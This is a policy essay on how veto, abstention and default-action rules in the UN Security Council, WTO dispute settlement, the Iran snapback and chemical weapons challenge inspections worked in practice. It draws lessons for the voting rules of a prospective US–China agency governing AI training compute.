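At the San Francisco conference, the smaller states asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural. In June 1945 the four sponsoring powers, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China, replied in a joint statement, which France endorsed. They thought the question would seldom arise over anything important. If it did, a decision that the matter was procedural would need seven votes, including those of all the permanent members, so any permanent member could block that decision and keep its veto over the matter.

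The statement also gave examples, which conflicted in the case of a committee of inquiry, since it is both a subsidiary body and a means of investigation. The sponsors listed the creation of subsidiary bodies as procedural, but they made investigations subject to the veto. They reasoned that an investigation might inflame a dispute and begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement.

This ambiguity determined the outcome of the Czechoslovak case. Communists had taken power in Prague in February 1948, and Chile accused the Soviet Union of helping them by threatening force. The Council considered a draft that would appoint a sub-committee to hear evidence. Supporters of the draft called the sub-committee a subsidiary body, while the Soviet Union called its work an investigation.

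On 24 May the Council's French president asked the members whether the vote on the draft should be procedural. Eight said yes, the Soviet Union and Ukraine said no, and one member abstained. Following the 1945 statement, the president ruled that the Soviet vote had made the draft non-procedural. Four elected members challenged him, but only six of the required seven members voted to overrule him. The Council then voted nine to two for the sub-committee, but a second Soviet veto defeated it.

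Two years later the same tactic failed. The People's Republic of China had complained that the United States was invading Taiwan, and in September 1950 Ecuador proposed inviting a representative from Beijing to attend the debate. The Council voted seven to three in favour. Taiwan's government, which then held China's seat, voted against the invitation and insisted that its vote was a veto. The United States also voted no but did not claim a veto.

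The British president asked whether the matter was procedural. Nine members said it was and only Taiwan's representative disagreed, so the president declared it procedural. The representative called this illegal and offered to take the question to the International Court of Justice. The president treated the protest as a challenge under the Council's rule 30, which says a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it. When he put the challenge to a vote, nobody voted for or against it or abstained, so the ruling and the invitation both stood.

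In 1959 the United States prepared for a double veto. Laos had accused North Vietnam of sending troops across its border, and Washington wanted the Council to send a fact-finding team. Months earlier, according to Time's *Asia*, the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge Jr., had told his staff to search the Council's records for a model that no one could veto. They chose an April 1946 resolution on Spain.

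An American position paper in *Laos 1959-1961* (1959), a file from the papers of UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld, describes a plan for the sub-committee to conduct "inquiries" instead of an "investigation" and to present facts to the Council without making findings or recommendations. If the Soviet Union attempted a double veto, the United States would ask the Council's president for a ruling, as in 1950.

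On 7 September the Council voted ten to one, with the Soviet Union opposed, to treat the draft as procedural. The Italian president ruled that the ten had prevailed, and nobody asked for a vote on the ruling. The Council then adopted the draft by the same margin. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* lists the four members of the sub-committee as Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia.

The Soviet Union called the resolution illegal, and its objection had some merit. According to the American paper, the team should go to Laos as soon as possible, although the text left that choice to the team. A note on Hammarskjöld's position, written two days after the vote and kept in *Laos 1959-1961*, argues that a committee's tasks determine whether it is procedural, whatever its sponsors call it. Because the Council had treated this committee as procedural, the note concludes, the team would exceed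 its powers if it acted like a formal investigative body.

The proposals on Czechoslovakia and Laos were much alike, and a large majority considered both procedural. The difference was that the Council's French president in 1948 felt bound by the 1945 statement and its Italian president in 1959 did not. James reports that the Council has not voted on such a question since.

### Why classification decides what a limited veto is worth

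In the earlier example of ten decisions, limiting two rivals' vetoes to harmful decisions doubled the value of membership. That gain disappears if each rival can also veto how a decision is classified, because either can then claim that any decision is subject to veto, which turns the limited veto into a full one.

If a majority can classify decisions, it could call a harmful decision procedural and pass it over a state's veto, which could leave that state worse off than if it had stayed out of the agency. The United States and China could agree on a list of decisions that carry a veto and still not know how much their vetoes would protect them until they had settled who would interpret the list.

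### A party to a dispute must abstain

Under the abstention rule, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting" in "decisions under Chapter VI, and under paragraph 3 of Article 52". Chapter VI lets the Council investigate a dispute and recommend terms for a peaceful settlement. Article 52 deals with settlement through regional organisations. In keeping with the Yalta formula, the rule omits Chapter VII, which covers sanctions and military force. According to Chesterman, states accepted that extending the rule that far would have been unrealistic.

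Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) identifies four conditions for the rule to apply. The decision must not be procedural, it must fall under one of the two provisions, there must be a dispute, and the member must be a party to it. A government that does not want to abstain can contest each condition.

The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain was tested in February 1946, within weeks of the Security Council's first meeting, when Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on their territory. Some members wanted to decide by a procedural vote whether a dispute existed, because otherwise a permanent member could veto that finding and avoid having to abstain. The Council chose not to settle the question. Britain and France denied that there was a dispute but abstained anyway. The Soviet Union then vetoed the draft resolution, which it could do because the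 rule applied only to parties to the dispute.

The abstention rule also applies to the state that brings the complaint. Britain abstained in 1947 on its own complaint against Albania over mines in the Corfu Channel, and India and Pakistan each abstained on their dispute while serving on the Council in the early 1950s.

In 1951 Egypt tried to extend the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. Israel had complained about Egyptian restrictions on ships in the Suez Canal, and Egypt argued that five Council members had to abstain because they had made similar complaints. That would have left six voters, one too few to adopt anything. The five, which included the United States, Britain and France, replied that only Israel and Egypt were parties, and all five voted for the resolution.

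The last abstention under the rule came in June 1960. Israeli agents had seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina and taken him to Israel. Argentina, then an elected member, complained to the Council and cited Article 27 when it declined to vote. The resolution passed by eight votes to none.

Security Council Report counts only six members that have acknowledged the rule by abstaining. Two of them, Britain and France, are permanent members, and neither has done so since 1947.

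### Russia and Ukraine

The rule is still in the Charter, but members have largely stopped enforcing it. When France circulated a draft on the war between Russia and Georgia in 2008, Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) called it unlikely that anyone would invoke the rule against Russia.

In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft that declared the referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" through dialogue, which placed it within Chapter VI. But Sievers and Daws (2017) observed in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no member told Russia to abstain. Australia seems to have alluded to the omission that October, and Ukraine asked the Council in 2014 and 2016 to apply the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from such votes.

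The argument returned in 2022, when Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* described abstention as obligatory in theory but voluntary in practice, and said that mainly small states such as Liechtenstein objected to this. On 25 February, the day after its full-scale invasion began, Russia vetoed a draft resolution demanding that it withdraw from Ukraine. Norway told the Council that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained.

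Russia was plainly a party to the dispute, and the sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII before the vote. But a demand that a state stop fighting and withdraw looks more like enforcement than mediation, so Russia could argue that the rule did not apply. That argument was weaker in 2014, when the draft called for talks.

In both years Russia cast the only vote against the draft, which had more than enough support to pass if Russia had abstained. The Council itself would then have condemned Russia's conduct, although Russia could still have vetoed any later sanctions.

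Lawyers have asked since the 1970s whether disuse has ended the obligatory abstention rule. The view that it still binds is more persuasive, because no one has repealed it and governments still invoke it. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, argues for reviving it and points to its importance since Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### Sorting an AI agency's decisions

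Under the Security Council's practice, putting a suspected training run on an AI agency's agenda and hearing from the chief inspector would count as procedural decisions. The great powers gave up the veto over such matters in 1945 and could do so again. Nearly all of the agency's eight main kinds of decision are substantive, however, so the procedural rule alone would leave them open to a veto.

Neither government has said which of the eight it would insist on blocking. Their conduct in other bodies suggests the following.

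| Decision | Would the United States or China insist on a veto? | Would the Charter's abstention rule help? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting a budget | Probably not | No, because no state stands accused |
| Appointing the head | Perhaps not, though either might fear a hostile candidate | No, for the same reason |
| Admitting members | China would, unless the treaty kept Taiwan out | No, for the same reason |
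| Finding violations | Perhaps not, if they could still block penalties | Yes |
| Ordering inspections | Yes on their own territory, probably not elsewhere | Yes |
| Setting compute limits | Yes | No, because a general limit is not a dispute |
| Imposing penalties | Yes | No, because the rule does not cover enforcement |
| Amending the treaty | Yes | No, because no state stands accused |

The IAEA is the best evidence for leaving budgets and appointments outside the veto. The United States and China both joined it, although neither can veto its budget or its choice of director-general. Both also accept that the chemical weapons organisation can find them in violation without their consent. But Russia's vetoes of the Syrian investigation in 2017 show that a great power may fear a verdict even when it can block the punishment, so the hardest decision is whether the veto should cover findings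 of violation.

### Who should settle disputes over classification

The drafters of an AI treaty could list the decisions that carry a veto. The General Assembly tried something similar in April 1949, when it recommended that the Security Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural. The five permanent members discussed the recommendation that October, but the Soviet Union would not accept the list.

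If the treaty itself listed which decisions could and could not be vetoed, the list would bind the agency's members, and governments could study it before signing. They would also have to decide how to treat decisions the list left out. The United States and China would probably want to be able to veto those, since each has more to fear from losing its own veto than from its rival gaining one.

But the 1945 statement also contained a list, which did not prevent the quarrel over Czechoslovakia. A list would work better if it described what a decision allowed people to do. For example, the treaty could protect any decision that let an outsider enter a data centre or read a model's code, whether its sponsors called it an inspection, an inquiry or a technical visit.

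A chair can rule within minutes, which matters when a training run may pass a limit in little more than a day. But the ruling depends on who is presiding. A Soviet president upheld the Soviet position on Greece in 1947, and Russia held the Security Council's rotating presidency when it vetoed the draft resolution on Ukraine in February 2022.

How the chair words the question of whether a matter is procedural can also affect the result. In June 1946 the Security Council's Mexican president ruled that a draft resolution on Spain was procedural and asked who agreed. Eight members did, but he considered himself overruled because two permanent members did not. In 1950 the British president instead asked who wanted to overrule him, so his ruling would stand unless enough members voted against it. An AI agency could have a neutral legal officer make these rulings, but its members would have to agree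 on who that was.

Judges would be more independent than a chair. Taiwan's representative proposed going to the International Court of Justice in 1950, and Egypt proposed the same in 1951 to test the abstention rule. The Council never voted on Egypt's request, because Egypt was not a member and no member would sponsor it. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting any state ask for a ruling and keeping a small panel of judges on call.

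The great powers' reluctance would be harder to overcome. Chesterman notes that only the United Kingdom, among the permanent five, accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and with significant reservations. The most promising basis for agreement is therefore a detailed list, with a panel to interpret it and a chair to make temporary rulings in emergencies.

### When a state's own laboratory is accused

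The closest precedent comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. It has no inspectors, but a member can bring a complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate. During the negotiations, states rejected a proposal that the five permanent members give up their veto, at least over these investigations.

Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022. It accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to send a commission to investigate. The UN's disarmament chief had said she knew of no such programme. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the commission. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained.

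An investigation of this kind falls within Chapter VI, so there was a strong case that both the accuser and the accused should have abstained, but neither did. The draft was seven votes short, so the American vote made no difference. The United States voted anyway, which suggests that it did not feel bound by the rule even when it had nothing to lose by obeying it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that the United States and China might accept such a limit, because both gave up their vote on challenge inspections of their own sites. But no challenge inspection has tested that promise, and neither country expected its future power to depend on chemical weapons.

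An accused state's willingness to abstain would also depend on who was left to vote. On a council of fifteen that needed nine votes, thirteen members would remain if accuser and accused both abstained, and any five of them could block an inspection by withholding support. The United States or China could accept abstaining if it was sure of five allies among them. On the two-member council in the MIRI draft, no one would be left to vote. Abstention would achieve little if Britain, France and Russia also had vetoes, because an ally could block the inspection on the accused state's behalf.

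The most likely bargain is narrow. Each government might abstain from votes on the facts and on visits to civilian data centres if it could exclude military sites and veto penalties. This would open most commercial laboratories to inspection but leave secret military work uninspected.

An accused government could still deny that it was a party to a dispute. It might argue that the laboratory belonged to a private company, or that there was no dispute because the agency's staff had raised the suspicion and no other state was involved. The treaty could prevent this by withholding the vote from the state where the suspected site was located, regardless of who owned the laboratory or made the accusation.

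## Rules under which action proceeds unless members agree to stop it

A treaty can let an accused government keep its vote but remove most of its power to block action by making action the default. Great powers have accepted such rules for trade rulings, UN sanctions on Iran and chemical weapons inspections.

### Trade rulings that the loser cannot block

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it, worked by positive consensus. Every member had to agree before a panel of experts could hear a government's complaint, and again before the panel's report could be adopted. The accused government could therefore block a ruling against itself. *Anatomy of the WTO Impasse* describes this weakness as widely recognised before the WTO was created.

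Governments used their power to block rulings less than one might expect, and the old system settled many disputes reasonably well. A member that blocked every ruling against it could expect others to block the rulings it won. Van den Bossche explains in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that, by custom, members did not block a consensus unless a vital national interest was at stake. But this meant that rulings were least likely in the most important disputes.

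Since 1995, the WTO has adopted rulings by negative consensus. Members adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or every member agrees to reject it, according to *Adoption and Implementation of Reports*. The loser can submit written objections and take part in the debate, but the winner can block the report's rejection by objecting. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. The same rule applies to setting up a panel and to letting the winner retaliate with tariffs.

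A dispute over bananas was heard under both rules. In 1993 and 1994, GATT panels ruled against the European Community's import system, which favoured former European colonies, and the Community blocked both reports. After a new complaint, the WTO adopted a ruling against it in September 1997. The new default produced a binding ruling fairly quickly, but compliance took another twelve years. The United States won permission in 1999 to put tariffs on $191 million a year of European goods, but Europe still did not agree a final settlement with Latin American producers until December 2009.

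The United States has also lost cases under the rule. Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of American trade policy, points to a series of adopted rulings against "zeroing", an American method of calculating whether foreign companies are selling goods too cheaply.

The United States wanted automatic rulings because European governments kept blocking reports on farm trade. Other governments wanted the United States to stop deciding for itself who had broken the rules and punishing them under American law. Both got what they wanted, because rulings became automatic and members promised not to retaliate without one. Members could also accept the risk of losing a case, because the worst penalty is a tariff in proportion to the harm. They kept positive consensus for new rules, which let a few members keep an agreement on electronic commerce out of the WTO's rulebook in 2025.

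In an AI agency, negative consensus would suit findings of violation. If a technical panel concluded that an American laboratory had exceeded the compute limit, the finding would stand unless every council member, including China, agreed to reject it. Governments would then fight over the choice of panellists instead. At the WTO, if the two sides can't agree on panellists within twenty days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them. An AI agency would need a similar fallback, or the accused could prevent a finding by never agreeing to a panel.

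China might accept such a rule if the United States promised not to cut off chips until a panel had ruled. The United States might accept it if a finding led only to modest penalties. But the WTO's usual remedy of letting the injured party suspend its own obligations would work poorly here. A retaliatory tariff mainly hurts the two countries in the dispute, but a Chinese laboratory that retaliated by training past the limit would add to the danger the treaty was meant to reduce.

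A determined state can defeat the rule by denying that the panel has authority over the subject. In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO could not review its national security decisions, and kept the tariffs. It could also stop the rulings from taking effect by appealing, because it had blocked the appointment of judges to hear appeals. The United States or China could call almost any case about advanced AI a matter of national security.

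### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the permanent five and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The United States and its allies wanted to be able to reverse that relief if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The Security Council's resolution 2231, which all fifteen members supported, solved this by making the return of the old sanctions the default. Diplomats call the mechanism "snapback". Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution regarding the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025) sets out the steps:

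1. A participant that believes Iran is seriously breaking the agreement takes the matter to a dispute process, which has up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that fails, the participant notifies the Security Council, and a thirty-day clock starts.
3. If no member has proposed a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution when the thirty days end, the old sanctions return without any further decision.

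The Council therefore votes on whether to continue the relief, not on whether to restore the sanctions. Russia could veto a resolution to continue the relief, but doing so would bring the sanctions back. To keep the relief, Russia needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France, so any one of Iran's three accusers could restore the sanctions with its veto.

The United States tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. In a letter to the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that it had a permanent right to start the process because resolution 2231 named it as a participant. The other participants and the Council's president disagreed. Secretary-General Guterres declined to act while the matter was uncertain, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s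 Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the agreement. In the summer of 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran had shut out inspectors, they offered to extend the deadline for permanently ending the sanctions if Iran readmitted the inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They reached no deal and notified the Council on 28 August. They had little time left, because Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of October and the mechanism would lapse on 18 October.

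South Korea, as president, introduced the required draft on 8 September. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against it and two abstained, according to the UN. The draft was five votes short, so nobody needed to veto it, although the United States had been expected to do so if necessary. On 26 September Russia and China proposed extending the agreement by six months and lost by the same margin. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), Russia's first version would also have suspended the Council's work on the agreement in the meantime, which would have disabled the mechanism. Russia dropped that clause after other members objected. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

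Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European governments had forfeited their right to complain by breaking their own commitments, and had skipped the dispute process. According to the UN, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". On 18 October, Russia, China and Iran wrote to the Council that resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's consideration of Iran's programme was over.

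The case against the Europeans was weaker than the one against the United States in 2020, because the Europeans had never left the agreement. France later told the Council that Guterres had acknowledged the sanctions' return, Anadolu reported. An automatic rule still depends on an official willing to declare that it has taken effect, which Guterres had refused to do in 2020.

The mechanism restored the sanctions but not the panel of experts that was supposed to monitor them. Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the mechanism's success by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. They could not, because appointments needed consensus and Russia and China rejected the UN's candidates in April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The two countries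 also opposed updates to the list of people and companies under sanctions. The panel had still not sat when they vetoed its renewal that September, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The committee that oversees the sanctions survived because it has no end date, but The National (2026) found it largely paralysed.

In March 2026, Russia and China tried to keep a briefing on the sanctions off the Council's agenda but lost the procedural vote eleven to two.

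### An emergency limit with the same default

Emergency limits in the MIRI draft lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Under a rule like the Iranian one, the tighter limit would remain unless the Council voted to lift it, so either the United States or China could keep it in force alone. The limit would have to apply from the first day, since a large cluster could pass the draft's training ceiling long before thirty days had passed.

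If governments could trigger the tighter limit themselves, they might use it for more than emergencies. In the earlier example, the present limit is 25.5, the United States wants 26 and China wants 25. Suppose that either can bring in a fallback limit of 24. At first neither would, because 24 is further than 25.5 from what each wants. But with algorithms improving threefold a year, both limits would allow steadily more capable systems. After about six months China would prefer the fallback, and the emergency rule would become its ordinary way of tightening the treaty. The United States would prefer the fallback too after a little over two and a half years. Requiring the agency's technical staff to certify a new danger first would make it harder to use the rule outside emergencies.

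Russia and China accepted the Iranian mechanism on favourable terms. It threatened Iran's economy rather than their own, and it would last only ten years. It also protected contracts that companies had signed with Iran before any sanctions returned, provided the work complied with the agreement and the Council's resolutions. The United States and China would be restricting themselves, so they would want the tighter limit to bind both equally and the power to impose it to expire. A treaty could hardly exempt training runs already under way, but it could let developers save their work and resume if the members lifted the limit.

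A government that wanted to escape the limit could claim, as others did over Iran, that its rival had lost the right to invoke the rule. The treaty should therefore state whether a member that breaks its own obligations keeps that right. It should also establish a permanent monitoring staff. If inspectors had to be appointed by consensus after an emergency began, a state that had failed to stop the limit could still prevent anyone from checking compliance.

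### Challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, only the other 39 members can vote, so the inspection goes ahead if any nine of them don't vote to stop it. The Council can keep discussing the case, but *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that this must not delay the inspectors.

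No member is known to have requested such an inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. Syria's conduct is evidence against deterrence as the explanation. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and continued the attacks. Other members relied on fact-finding missions, which worked with Syria's consent, instead of demanding entry to a site.

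Political risks better explain why governments hold back from requesting inspections. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about a site, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will seem to have been cleared. The accused may also request an inspection in return. Governments have less risky options too. In 2021, Britain and 44 other countries used the convention to put formal questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, without requesting an inspection. The United States has repeatedly accused other members of violations but has never requested an inspection. Some officials and analysts warned years ago that the procedure would stop deterring violations if nobody used it.

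An AI agency would therefore need more than the voting rule. If only governments could request inspections, the United States and China might both hold back for fear of what the other would demand to see in return. The agency's staff could instead make the request when chip records or electricity use looked suspicious. Or each government could have a yearly quota of inspections that everyone expected it to use, so that a request would no longer be an accusation.

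The council's size also affects whether members can stop an inspection. On a council of fifteen, the accuser and the accused would stand aside, and twelve of the remaining thirteen members would have to agree to stop it. On the MIRI draft's council of two, nobody would be left to stop even a frivolous inspection. The two governments would probably want an independent official to screen requests. They might also want to charge the accuser for an abusive request, which the chemical weapons rules already allow.

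Both countries have accepted this default for chemical sites, but they would worry more about secrets in a data centre. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, point out that the United States rejected a system to verify the ban on biological weapons partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information. They expect governments to allow more openness about AI if the danger seems greater. Inspectors who counted chips and read sealed usage meters without seeing a model's code would be easier to accept than inspectors with free access.

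The chemical weapons rules already contain such protections, and a state that cheats could exploit them. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site. During those five days, an AI developer could finish a training run, send the model elsewhere over a network and erase the records while inspectors watched the gates. The state may also cover equipment and log off computers, which would not necessarily hide a chemical plant but could conceal what inspectors came to see in a data centre. An AI treaty would need much faster entry and usage records that the operator could not alter. Even then, a government willing to bear the consequences could refuse to let inspectors in.

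## Vetoes over appointments: the UN Secretary-General and the WTO's appeal judges

People have to apply even automatic rules, so a government that cannot block a decision may still be able to block the appointment of whoever would make it. The United States has stopped the World Trade Organization from hearing appeals since December 2019 by blocking the appointment of appeal judges. Disagreement among the five permanent members of the Security Council could leave the United Nations without a Secretary-General on 1 January 2027.

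### How the UN chooses its Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". A recommendation needs nine votes in the Council, and any permanent member can veto it. By convention the Council recommends only one candidate, and the Assembly has never rejected its choice. Many governments would like to discuss having the Council recommend several candidates instead. Donaldson (2023), in *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*, reports that only the permanent five and one or two other states have actively opposed this.

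The Council tests candidates in private straw polls before it votes formally. Each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In early rounds the ballots look alike, so a candidate with three "discourage" votes cannot tell whether any of them signals a veto. In later rounds the permanent members use red ballots and the elected members use white ones. A single red "discourage" in practice ends a candidacy, according to the Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question*. The Council does not publish the results, but they usually leak quickly.

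Straw polls have nearly ended formal vetoes of candidates for UN Secretary-General. Simonoff (2025), in *The Process for Selecting the Secretary-General of the United Nations*, found only one since the polls emerged in 1981. Permanent members still reject candidates, but now mostly through hidden vetoes.

### Deadlocks from 1950 to 1996

In October 1950, during the Korean War, the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway. The United States supported Lie and threatened to veto anyone else, according to Prokerala's *UN may need contingency plan*. On 1 November the General Assembly extended his term by three years without a recommendation from the Security Council. Lie's supporters argued that the Assembly was only amending its own 1946 resolution, which had set the length of his term, according to the Global Observatory's *Avoiding Deadlock in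 the Selection of a New UN Secretary-General* (2026). The Soviet Union called the extension illegal and refused to deal with him. Lie announced his resignation in November 1952 and left the following April, when Dag Hammarskjöld took over.

Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, and the post stayed empty for nearly seven weeks. His American assistant, Andrew Cordier, ran the Secretariat over Soviet objections. But Cordier had no authority to change the size, strategy or rules of engagement of the UN force in the Congo, and the Council was too divided to change them itself. The Soviet Union proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each from the Western, Communist and non-aligned countries, who would all have to agree before acting. This would have given each bloc a veto inside the Secretariat as well. The idea won little support, and in November U Thant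 of Burma became acting Secretary-General.

In 1981 Kurt Waldheim of Austria sought a third term as UN Secretary-General against Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. China wanted someone from a developing country and repeatedly vetoed Waldheim, while the United States did the same to Salim. After sixteen rounds of voting over six weeks, the Security Council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, asked both men to step aside and polled the members informally about other candidates. The Council approved Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru on 11 December. China and the United States could each block a candidate but not install one, so the job went to someone neither had strong reason to oppose.

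The only formal veto since 1981 came in 1996, when the United States refused Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt a second term that the other fourteen members supported. The Council approved Kofi Annan of Ghana on 13 December. In both 1981 and 1996, the members agreed on a candidate less than three weeks before the term ended, which suggests that they treated that date as a deadline.

### The contest of 2026

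António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council chose him in 2016 after six straw polls, but it has held ten without agreeing on his successor. Members used coloured ballots in the sixth, on 16 October, then returned to plain ones for the next two after new candidates entered (Xinhua, *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief*, 2026). In the ninth, on 20 November, at least two permanent members reportedly opposed each of the eight candidates (Arete News, *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes*, 2026). The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, then urged the weaker candidates to step aside (Massoud, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*, 2026).

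None of the four leading candidates was acceptable to all five permanent members in the tenth poll, on 30 November, either, according to leaked results in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
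| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Of these four, only Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had the nine votes needed for a recommendation. Only the threat of a veto stood in her way, and the Lowy Institute names the United States and Russia as her suspected opponents. Nusseibeh needed one more vote, and one permanent member still had to change its mind. But the number of permanent members opposing her had fallen from three to one in ten days, so a compromise could still come quickly.

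The Lowy Institute argues that the five governments want incompatible things from the Secretary-General, and that some may find a vacancy or a weak caretaker convenient. In The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026), Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention think tank, partly defends the process, suggesting that the mess may be necessary to get a leader the big powers will listen to. Lie's last years support Gowan's point, since the Assembly kept Lie in office but could not make Moscow work with him. But the benefit depends on the five eventually agreeing on someone.

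By 4 December the UN had announced no plan for a vacancy, and the Charter contains no line of succession. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a procedure for an "unforeseen interruption" in a Secretary-General's term, but the end of a term on a known date is not unforeseen. Even if the procedure applied, it would only start a faster selection, subject to the same vetoes.

The other options are also difficult. Guterres has said he will not stay on as a caretaker. Waltz has raised the possibility of appointing one, although the Lowy Institute reports that Washington has signalled resistance to an acting appointee. If members followed the 1961 precedent, an acting Secretary-General would need a Council recommendation, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The Deputy Secretary-General, Amina Mohammed, might take charge informally, as Cordier did, but the Global Observatory warns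 that she would have no legal basis for decisions reserved for the Secretary-General, such as appointing senior staff and submitting the core budget.

The General Assembly could also try to act by itself, as it did for Lie. The Global Observatory suggests that it could rely on the Uniting for Peace resolution, but that resolution covers threats to peace, not vacant posts. Simonoff concludes that the Assembly cannot appoint anyone without the Council, citing a 1950 opinion of the International Court of Justice on similar wording about admitting new members. His reading is closer to the Charter's text. Lie's supporters could point out that the Council had recommended him once, but a new candidate would have no recommendation.

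### How the United States stopped WTO appeals

The WTO's Appellate Body is supposed to have seven judges, who serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. Three of them hear each appeal. WTO members adopt a ruling unless they all agree to reject it (negative consensus), but they appoint a judge only if no member objects (positive consensus), so a single country can block every appointment.

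In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean appeal judge at the WTO, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every replacement. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear a new appeal, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments.

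American officials complain that the judges went beyond correcting legal errors and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Their main example is zeroing, an issue the United States believes the negotiators deliberately left open. They also object that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, treated earlier rulings almost as binding precedent and finished cases after their own terms had ended. In October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. These complaints have some force because, under negative consensus, no government could block a ruling it thought had rewritten the treaty, and a formal reinterpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the members. But by refusing all appointments, the United States has also stopped appeals that have nothing to do with its complaints.

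Members cannot adopt a panel's report until any appeal is over, and the blockade has left no judges to decide appeals. Any loser can therefore block a ruling by "appealing into the void", much as losers could block reports under GATT. India did this in 2022 after losing a case on sugar subsidies, and Indonesia did it that December after losing one on nickel exports. The blockade has also hurt the United States, which imposed it. In 2023 a panel ruled against China's retaliatory tariffs on American goods, and China appealed.

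On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO begin choosing appeal judges, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Canada, Brazil and other WTO members set up a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which participants send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators. By mid-2025 it covered more than fifty of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU's countries separately. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled against China in a dispute with the EU over patent lawsuits. China's participation shows that a great power can voluntarily accept appeal rulings that it could have avoided. But the arrangement does not cover disputes with the United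 States, which has not joined.

The blockade would have been much less useful if the treaty had said that a panel's report takes effect when no judges are available to hear an appeal. Emptying the Appellate Body would then have denied losing countries an appeal, but the ruling would still have applied to them. At a session in October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. Doing so might also address part of the American complaint, which is mostly about the appeal judges.

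### An AI agency's director and inspectors

The United States and China could each give up the power to veto findings of violation and then regain it by refusing to approve the people who make those findings. One objection to an appointment can stop many later decisions. The objecting government also never has to defend a particular training run, because it can say it doubts the candidate's independence.

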